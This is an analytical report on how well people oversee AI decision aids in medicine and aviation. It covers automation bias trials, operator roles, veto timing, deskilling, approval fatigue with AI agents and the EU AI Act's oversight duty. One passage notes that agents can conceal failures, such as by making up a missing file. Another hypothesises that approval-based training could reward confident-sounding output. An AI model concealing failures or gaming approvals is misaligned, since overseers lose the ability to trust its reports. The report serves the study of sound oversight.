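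What a joint accuracy score means depends on how well the operators and the AI system would each do alone. A joint score of 80% is a large gain if the operators would have scored 65% without help, but if they would have scored 85%, the system has made them worse. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians working without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested having the AI system give its opinion before or after the clinician's. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources,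 but neither clearly beat the AI system working alone.

Acceptance is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because an operator who gives the same wrong answer as the system may have reached it independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records the person's decision before and after the advice. It counts over-reliance only when the person was right at first, the advice was wrong and the person changed their mind.

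This method can underestimate over-reliance, because asking people to commit to an answer first is also a known way of reducing it, as *Trusting the Tool* notes. If an airline measures reliance this way and then introduces a system that shows its answer immediately, crews may follow wrong advice more often than they did in the test.

Researchers usually plant extra errors in experiments, because a system that is right in 99% of cases would make only about two errors in 200, too few to show how people deal with them. But people who see an error in every third case may become warier than they would be at work. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* mentions a classic finding that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Experiments with many planted errors could therefore underestimate how often operators would miss a rare one.

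### Trials that planted wrong advice

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw the recommendations unchanged, while the others saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

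The loss from reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than that, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error and some participants didn't consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. The trial was also small, and its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, while the results cover 44.

A trial in Spain shows why researchers need a baseline. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested likely diagnoses, which physicians saw in a random selection of consultations. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their three guesses in 74.6% of consultations with the suggestions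 and 62.3% without them.

When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of the consultations where the suggestion was visible. Physicians who couldn't see the suggestion made the same error in 38.8%, so the first figure alone would exaggerate over-reliance. About two-thirds of the matching errors might have happened anyway, perhaps because the same symptoms misled the physician and the program. The remaining difference of 17 points could be chance (P = .09). At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, so an independent repeat would be worthwhile.

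Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both trust and reliance. They gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, with 10 correct and 11 wrong AI recommendations. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on a seven-point scale for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it, then learned whether it was correct.

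On average, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones. From the questionnaire alone, their trust would have seemed fairly well calibrated. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones. The true acceptance rates may be slightly higher, because Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

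Feedback did not help much either. The advice was wrong more than half the time, and participants learned this case by case, but their ratings fell by only about half a point over the series. The ratings fell in only one of the two sets of cases.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) suggests why people may not learn from such evidence. Its first experiment recruited people online who said they worked as doctors, and 105 remained after checks. Each treated 60 imaginary patients, half of whom an AI system had labelled as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw each patient's outcome.

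The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 patients in the first group would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 in the second. The labels therefore seemed accurate, but only because the doctors had acted on them. Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. They would have had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group to discover the error, and they had left few "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

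Neither the doctors' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability predicted how strongly they followed the labels. No group received the same labels from a different source, so the experiment doesn't show that the word "AI" affected the results. In an earlier version with members of the public, Vinas and colleagues had found a similar pattern without using the word.

### When operators reject good advice

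All these trials concern people who follow wrong advice, but over-reliance isn't universal. In 2023, Küper and colleagues collected data from 223 dermatologists, who classified 24 sets of skin images and could change their answers after seeing AI advice. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the advice was right, but the dermatologist switched in only 139 (10%). In 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the advice was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 (86%).

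Together, they corrected 139 errors and introduced 82, a net gain of 57 in more than 5,300 decisions, so the advice improved their accuracy by only about 1%. They resisted bad advice well, but mostly because they resisted advice in general. Having to answer first may have made them less willing to change their answers. People who generally trusted technology more relied on the advice slightly more, and those with more medical experience relied on it less.

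Clinicians were much more willing to change their minds in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. They initially disagreed with an AI system in 499 of 1,300 assessments and accepted its answer in 395 of those. Their final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where they accepted the system's answer and 32% of the cases where they rejected it. Encouraging these clinicians to override the system more often would probably have made them less accurate.

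In that study, after receiving AI support, clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician had initially agreed with the AI system, so following it can't explain the change. Counting all 46 as over-reliance would have more than tripled its apparent frequency.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* also found under-reliance, with examiners disregarding correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Acceptance rates vary so much between studies that an analyst can't apply one study's rate to a cockpit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

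### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Many designers hope that explanations will help people catch a system's errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

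| What the radiologists saw | AI system's accuracy alone | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues say this is because the reasoning helps physicians judge whether the advice is right. But their figures show that radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation, so some of the benefit must have come from something else, such as more accurate advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage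 disappeared, although this also removed the cases where the format could matter most.

The list did worst, perhaps because it led radiologists to consider only the five diagnoses on it. COMBI could have the same problem, since its shortlist leaves out most airports. Still, the comparison rests on few errors. At 80% accuracy over 20 cases, the step-by-step version was wrong in only four, and the other formats were wrong in partly different cases. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so asking which they preferred would not have revealed the problem with the list.

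The step-by-step answers were about three times as long as the plain ones, but the radiologists were no more likely to follow them when they were wrong. This suggests that fluent text does not by itself increase reliance on wrong advice, but the evidence is indirect because all the versions came from the same language model and all contained fluent prose.

Earlier work also suggests that not every explanation helps. In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI predictions made clinicians less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) connects this result with a 2023 finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier than blind acceptance. For COMBI, this favours showing the length of each runway beside the length the aircraft needs. A pilot can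 compare those two numbers at a glance, but a paragraph on how the model weighed its options would take longer to read and not give the pilot anything to check.

### Confidence displays and training

A display of confidence shows the operator how likely the advice is to be right. The best recent evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which reports a trial with 72 physicians, all trained in AI. They assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the system's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

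The higher overall score is encouraging, but the true effect could be quite small. Physicians saw the general figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The score may also have risen because they handled the right answers better, not because they rejected more of the wrong ones. The traffic light was based on an average rating from three language models of different families rather than ChatGPT's own confidence, so the physicians in effect had extra opinions. Such a light would fail when all three models made the same mistake, and a green light beside a wrong answer might be worse than no light.

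Operators' confidence is a poor measure of whether they trust an AI system when they should. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI system advised correctly and 40.0% when it didn't. They tended to feel more confident with the system's help, but their confidence didn't vary with whether its advice was correct.

Training has the weakest evidence of the three. Qazi's trial shows that physicians can still follow wrong advice after a 20-hour course. The trial doesn't show that the course had no effect, because it didn't include untrained physicians, who might have done considerably worse.

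*Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry* (Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok, 2026) describes training at Turkish Airlines in which instructors deliberately introduce ambiguous, conflicting or degraded AI outputs. Sarikaya and colleagues say this supports calibrated trust. The idea is sensible, since people who have only seen a system work have had no chance to learn what its failures look like. But the study relied on interviews and documents and did not measure how often trainees accepted wrong advice before and after the training.

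They also report that staff from different cultures may read the same AI output differently. Where people defer more to authority, they may take the system's advice as what the company wants and be reluctant to question it. If so, the trainers have to do more than teach staff how the system works, because a dispatcher may correctly suspect that the advice is wrong and still follow it. A test of the dispatcher's understanding of the system would not reveal this.

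An airline could test such a course by giving half of its trainees the exercises with faulty outputs and the other half the same hours of ordinary practice. Both groups would then work through new cases with a mix of right and wrong advice. The analyst would have to measure how often trainees accept each kind, because a course that teaches people to distrust everything would also reduce the amount of wrong advice they accept.

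## Defining the operator's role and checking that a person can fill it

An operator whose trust is well calibrated can still fail to stop a bad decision, because the job may provide too little time or no means to act. An analyst can write down the operator's role before the system enters service and check whether a person could fill it, rather than leaving the operator whatever tasks the designers haven't automated.

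### Five roles and what each one requires

People often describe these roles with phrases like "human in the loop", which are a poor guide because their meanings vary. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced "human in the loop" to work on missile fire control in the 1950s. Engineers treated the person as a component of the control system and wanted the person's task to be mathematically as simple as an amplifier's. Later writers used the phrase for anyone who monitors a system, trains an algorithm, or is involved in any way at all. "Human on the loop" has meant both watching a process and actively guiding it. Two managers who agree that ISA, the runway-sequencing aid, needs a human in the loop may therefore have different jobs in mind.

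It is clearer to say what the person does, and then what information, time, skill and authority this takes:

| Role | Information | Time | Skill | Authority | Sign that something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task with advice | Reasons for the advice, and a second source | Enough to form a view of one's own | Could do the task unaided | Can ignore the advice without penalty | Nearly always takes the first suggestion |
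| Approves each action | What the action will change | Enough for each request at the rate they arrive | Can foresee the consequences | A refusal stops the action | Approves complicated actions as fast as simple ones |
| Supervises with a veto | Notice of every change, and the deadline | Enough to object before the deadline | Can recognise a wrong choice quickly | A veto takes effect at once | Objections arrive too late, or stop in busy periods |
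| Handles exceptions | An alert, and what led up to it | Enough to rebuild a picture of the situation | Can manage rare, difficult cases | Can take control of whatever is going wrong | Has to reverse the first action after an alert |
| Shares the task as a partner | Who holds each task, and what the system will do next | Enough to agree on a new division | Knows enough about the system's tasks to take them back | Can reassign tasks | Both correct the same fault, or neither does |

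COMBI, the diversion aid, mostly leaves the crew in the first role, and ISA gives the controller a veto. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* includes an example of the fourth role, in which an AI system coordinates drones and sky-taxis over a city and a person intervenes only when necessary. The pilot is a partner in EASA's example of a descent, where the AI system manages speed and the pilot manages attitude.

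The signs in the last column are reasons to look more closely, not proof. A controller who vetoes nothing for an hour may have lacked the time, missed the changes, or had nothing to object to. The needs also conflict. For example, a fuller explanation gives the controller more information but takes longer to read.

Authority is the hardest to judge from a design document. A dispatcher may be able to reject the system's plan but have a manager who wants an explanation for every rejection. The analyst has to find out what happened to the last few people who rejected a plan.

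### A time budget for a veto

Time is easier to check, because an analyst can measure each step and add them up. Suppose ISA gives the controller 30 seconds to reject a new order of aircraft. The other figures here are also invented:

| Step | Quiet period | Busy period |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | 4 s | 18 s |
| Understand what changed and why | 8 s | 12 s |
| Decide whether to object | 6 s | 8 s |
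| Reject the order | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 20 s | 40 s |
| Compared with the 30 s allowed | 10 s to spare | 10 s too long |

The same controller has time to use the veto in the quiet period but not in the busy one. Noticing the change accounts for 14 of the 20 extra seconds. If a better explanation halved the time needed to understand the change, the busy total would still be 34 seconds, which is too long. A sound that cut noticing from 18 seconds to 6 would bring the total down to 28 seconds, just within the time available.

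A trial would produce a range of times instead of one total, so the analyst should report how often controllers finish within the limit. Suppose ISA makes 12 changes an hour and one in 50 is wrong, so that a wrong order appears about every four hours. If controllers finish all four steps in time for 70% of changes, a wrong order takes effect without a usable chance to object about every 14 hours. The veto fails more often than this if ISA makes more errors in heavy traffic. A controller who has enough time may still not see that the order is wrong.

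Lengthening the window doesn't always help, because the aircraft keep moving while the controller thinks. The designer could instead have ISA keep the old order unless the controller approves the new one. The controller would then lose some of ISA's good suggestions in busy periods, which may be acceptable if the old order is safe.

### Bainbridge's ironies and Endsley's update

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt with industrial plants and flight decks, explained why people so often do badly at the work automation leaves them. Engineers automate a task partly because people are unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the automation, which people are particularly unreliable at doing. If engineers chose a computer because it can weigh more information in less time than a person, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether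 the result looks reasonable.

The other ironies concern skill. Operators take over when something abnormal has happened and they need more skill than usual, but the automation has given them less practice. This applies to thinking as well as to handling the controls, since an operator who seldom works out what a plant is doing gets slower at it. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they learn the least from ordinary work.

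Mica Endsley, known for her research on situation awareness, updated the list in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She argued that AI is still not very intelligent, so people have to compensate for its shortcomings, and that they get worse at this as AI becomes more capable. A system that adapts is harder to understand, and the limits and biases of a more sophisticated one may be harder to see. The more naturally a system communicates, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it. Bainbridge described operators who were out of practice with machines whose rules stayed the same. People who work with AI may also have an outdated idea of the system, for example because its developers have retrained it.

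When autopilots arrived, some specialists suggested that computers should monitor pilots, rather than the other way around, as Communications of the ACM recounts. The pilots would keep practising, and the computers could monitor them without getting tired. FOCUS, which checks where a startled pilot is looking, works a little like this. The idea is less useful for tasks that a machine does because people are too slow.

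### Evidence on taking over and losing skill

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made people perform worse when the automation failed. This decline was most marked once the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In the table of roles, that is roughly the step from doing the task with advice to approving or vetoing the system's choices.

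Most evidence on takeover times comes from driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated automated car, either watching it or reading a magazine, and take control when the car prompted them. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for those watching and 6.1 seconds for those reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. A design that allowed eight seconds would therefore give the typical driver enough time, but not the slowest drivers.

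The drivers weren't in an emergency and knew that a prompt would come, so some may have taken their time. But timing stopped when they took control, and a driver can hold the wheel before understanding the traffic. The size of both effects is unknown, and an analyst shouldn't copy the figures into a time budget for a control tower.

Pilots seem to lose some skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning remained mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments. More hand-flying alone may therefore give pilots practice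 in the skills that need it least.

The most discussed recent evidence of skill loss is from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the system in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

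| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, so finding fewer of them matters. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Vatn and Myklebust cite the study when they warn that relying on AI can cause deskilling.

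The study can't establish that the AI system caused the drop. It was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the system, so a change in the patients, the workload or the way centres scheduled examinations could account for some of the drop. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex, but could do so only for factors they had recorded.

It is also uncertain whether the doctors had lost a skill. Three months is a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise a polyp. They may have become used to the system pointing out polyps, and searched less thoroughly when it was off. In that case a reminder or a few unaided sessions might restore their performance, whereas a real loss of skill would need retraining. The study didn't follow the doctors long enough to tell. It still gives hospitals a good reason to keep measuring unaided performance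 after they introduce such a system, and doing so takes few resources.

### When people and AI do better together

Giving a person the final say makes sense for accuracy only if the person improves on the machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI system alone and the two together performed.

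On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. A hospital that compares its doctors' performance before and after they get an AI system could therefore see a large improvement, even if using the system's answers unchanged would have improved results more.

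Two patterns within the average matter for the choice of role. Combinations tended to lose performance when people decided between options and did better when people created something, such as a text or an image, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. Combinations also gained performance when people alone were better than the AI system alone, and lost it when the AI system was better. A likely reason is that people who are better at a task can also tell when the system is wrong, while people who are worse at it override the system when it is right.

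Later work hasn't overturned this. In the study by Everett and colleagues, for example, clinicians who used an AI system didn't clearly beat the system alone. Ju and Aral's advertising experiment can't settle the question for creative work, because it tested neither people nor the agent alone.

An AI system's outperforming controllers at sequencing aircraft is not enough reason to remove the controller's veto. The experiments mostly scored average accuracy over ordinary cases, whereas a veto exists for the rare case in which the system is badly wrong. A controller who slightly worsens a hundred acceptable sequences but stops one collision is worth having, and an average score could count that as a loss. The meta-analysis does undermine the common assumption that adding a person to a good system can be trusted to make it safer without checking.

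### Approving everything or handling exceptions

The choice of role matters more with an AI agent because it can ask for approval dozens of times in one job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents wear down the people who are supposed to oversee them. The user is the safety check but also wants the work finished. Each request comes with a long record of plans, tools and reasoning, which the agent produces faster than anyone can read. Users stop paying attention to what they approve, which developers call approval fatigue. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

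Mitchell and her co-authors add a possible feedback loop that the operators Bainbridge described never faced. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that the agent did well and train it on them. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and reads easily, training will favour those qualities. This could happen even if the agent has no aim of deceiving anyone. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't claim to have observed it.

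Their summary, "oversight degrades the overseer", is stronger than the evidence behind it. This is a position paper with no new experiment. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to write or program, not people who supervise it, and some consists of developers' accounts of their own boredom. The slogan also combines tiredness, which builds up over an afternoon and eases with a break, with loss of skill, which may take months and which a break does not help.

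The alternative is to supervise by exception. The agent works on its own within set limits and calls a person only when something falls outside them. Nobody could properly review every turn of a hundred drones, and a person who had to approve them all would soon do so without checking. According to Communications of the ACM, less detailed oversight is also acceptable where people understand the system's behaviour well and little is at stake. The meta-analysis gives this approach some support, since a person who intervenes less has fewer chances to spoil good decisions.

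The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose include rules on what an agent may do without asking, so that people save their attention for real decisions, and reviews of a whole batch of related work instead of each step. The two sides still disagree about whether someone who sees only the exceptions can deal with them. Bainbridge's argument suggests that this person will be the least prepared to do so.

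Supervision by exception is reasonable where something other than the agent raises the alarm, such as a separate sensor or a fixed rule, and where the system can wait safely for an answer. A system that doesn't recognise its own error won't alert anyone, and the car in Tempe sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Agents can also conceal a failure, for instance by making up a file they couldn't find. Whether waiting is safe depends on the system. A small drone can often hover or land, but an airliner can't stop in flight while its crew work out what is wrong. Where these conditions aren't met, it is safer to require approval, but only for the few actions that would be hard to undo.

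Under either arrangement, an organisation can check whether people are still paying attention. It can plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the overseer catches, or see whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their work to score well. A controller who knows that managers count vetoes can easily issue more of them. The organisation should also separate the overseer's job from that of anyone who benefits when the work is approved, and drop output targets that penalise careful review.

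Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The reply is fair, although some adaptation is possible, as in aviation, where it took simulators, recurrent training and regular checks as well as time.

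### Changing how crews train

Airlines train pilots in crew resource management, which covers how a crew shares information, divides work and challenges a decision that looks wrong. A standard case is the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. Investigators cited the junior crew's reluctance to challenge the KLM captain as a contributing factor. An AI system complicates the lesson because a pilot may be as reluctant to question output that seems certain as to question a senior colleague, and a captain may dismiss the system's warning as readily as a first officer's.

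Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human*, concentrate on pilot confusion. With older automation, pilots were mainly confused about which mode it was in. With an AI system, they may know what it is doing but not why, or whether it is still working towards the pilots' goals. This confusion can last longer because no single event reveals it.

Ziakkas and colleagues want instructors to assess how a crew handles confusion, instead of treating it as a personal failing. A good crew would notice its uncertainty, voice it, and state how the system's output differs from what it expected. If COMBI puts a distant airport first, for example, one pilot might say, "I expected the nearer one, so let's check its runway before we turn." Some simulator exercises should have no clear right answer, so that pilots practise working through doubt as well as spotting planted faults.

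These proposals rest on an analysis of existing training frameworks, not on a trial comparing crews trained this way with crews who weren't. Regulators also have no shared list of the competencies a pilot needs for working with AI. Having crews put their doubts into words takes little effort and fits what crew resource management already teaches, so an airline could adopt it early. Exercises in navigating and diagnosing without automation deserve at least equal time, given how Casner's pilots performed.

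### The oversight duty in the EU's AI Act

In Europe, human oversight is also becoming a legal duty. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers have to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
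- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The list covers information, skill and authority, but not time. An analyst has to derive the time requirement from the word "effectively", since a controller with 30 seconds for a 40-second job can't oversee a system effectively. The duty also varies with the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. Article 14 specifies a number of overseers only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing.

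The EU has postponed the duty. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

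Article 14 won't apply directly to aircraft on either date, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to civil aviation and Article 14 isn't one of them. Instead, when the Commission adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The 2026 regulation added this instruction to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation law. An airline's oversight duties will therefore come from aviation rules that EASA is still preparing. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports EASA's statement that its second proposal will link the Act's requirements to aviation rules.

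The requirements for a system may depend on whether it counts as a safety component. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it solely assists users, improves efficiency or adds convenience. FOCUS would probably qualify, because its purpose is to help a startled pilot recover. COMBI's developers could describe it as a safety aid or as a convenience for busy crews, and the description might affect which requirements the aviation rules have to reflect.

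The Act prohibits certain practices, not types of model, so its text doesn't support Kirwan's claim that it rules out language models in safety-critical systems because they invent facts. The 2026 regulation also adds a code for organisations that want to assess high-risk systems based on generative AI, which would be pointless if nobody were allowed to sell them. The regulation's list of codes doesn't cover aircraft, but EASA shows no sign of treating the subject as closed either, since Ryan reports that its September conference included sessions on research into language models. Kirwan may turn out to be right in practice, because a model that makes up answers would have difficulty meeting requirements for accuracy and robustness, but unlike a ban, that is a difficulty a developer could try to overcome.

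### Human readiness levels

Article 14 sets out what an overseer must be able to do, but not how a developer shows that real people can do it. Engineers already rate how mature a technology is on a nine-step scale of technology readiness. The human readiness level scale, an American standard from 2021, does the same for the fit between a system and its users. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, list the levels. The examples for ISA's veto are illustrations:

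| Level | What the developer has to show | Example for ISA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles of the relevant human behaviour | How quickly controllers notice changes on a screen |
| 2 | Concepts and guidelines centred on people | Ways to mark a new order |
| 3 | Requirements that support human performance | Controllers can object in time during a busy hour |
| 4 | Modelling and tests of parts of the task | A time budget, and trials of the display alone |
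| 5 | Evaluation of prototypes in realistic simulations of parts of the task | Controllers use ISA on simulated traffic |
| 6 | A mature design in a realistic simulator or real setting | A complete tower simulation, with radio calls and emergencies |
| 7 | Tests in the operating environment with real equipment and typical users | Trials in a working tower |
| 8 | Approval of the completed system in operations | Approval of ISA and its procedures |
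| 9 | Successful use in the full range of conditions, with monitoring | Regular checks of missed and late vetoes |

Judging by the published accounts, ISA is probably around level 5. Its technology could be further along, and a tower could take a gap between the two scales as a warning that the program works but nobody has shown that controllers can work with it.

Yalim and Handley adapt the scale to AI by requiring evidence about both the model and the people at every level. They illustrate this with a program that ranks maintenance jobs from records of past failures. At level 1, the developers identify which records the model needs and study how engineers and managers interpret them. At level 4, they train and tune the model and try an early version with maintenance staff. The case shows how to fill in the scale, but not that systems that pass every level cause fewer accidents.

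Vatn and Myklebust consider the scale usable for AI, but point out that there are still no human factors standards specifically for modern AI systems. The level alone also doesn't show the conditions of the test. A developer could reach level 6 with rested volunteers who had plenty of time, so each assessment should state whether the operators had the information, time, skill and authority that the role requires.

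The scale also assumes that a system keeps any level it reaches. Once developers retrain ISA, the earlier trials are evidence about a model no longer in use. If the new version changes the order more often, or at different moments, the controller's 30 seconds may no longer be enough, and the developer would have to repeat at least the busy-hour tests before claiming the old level.
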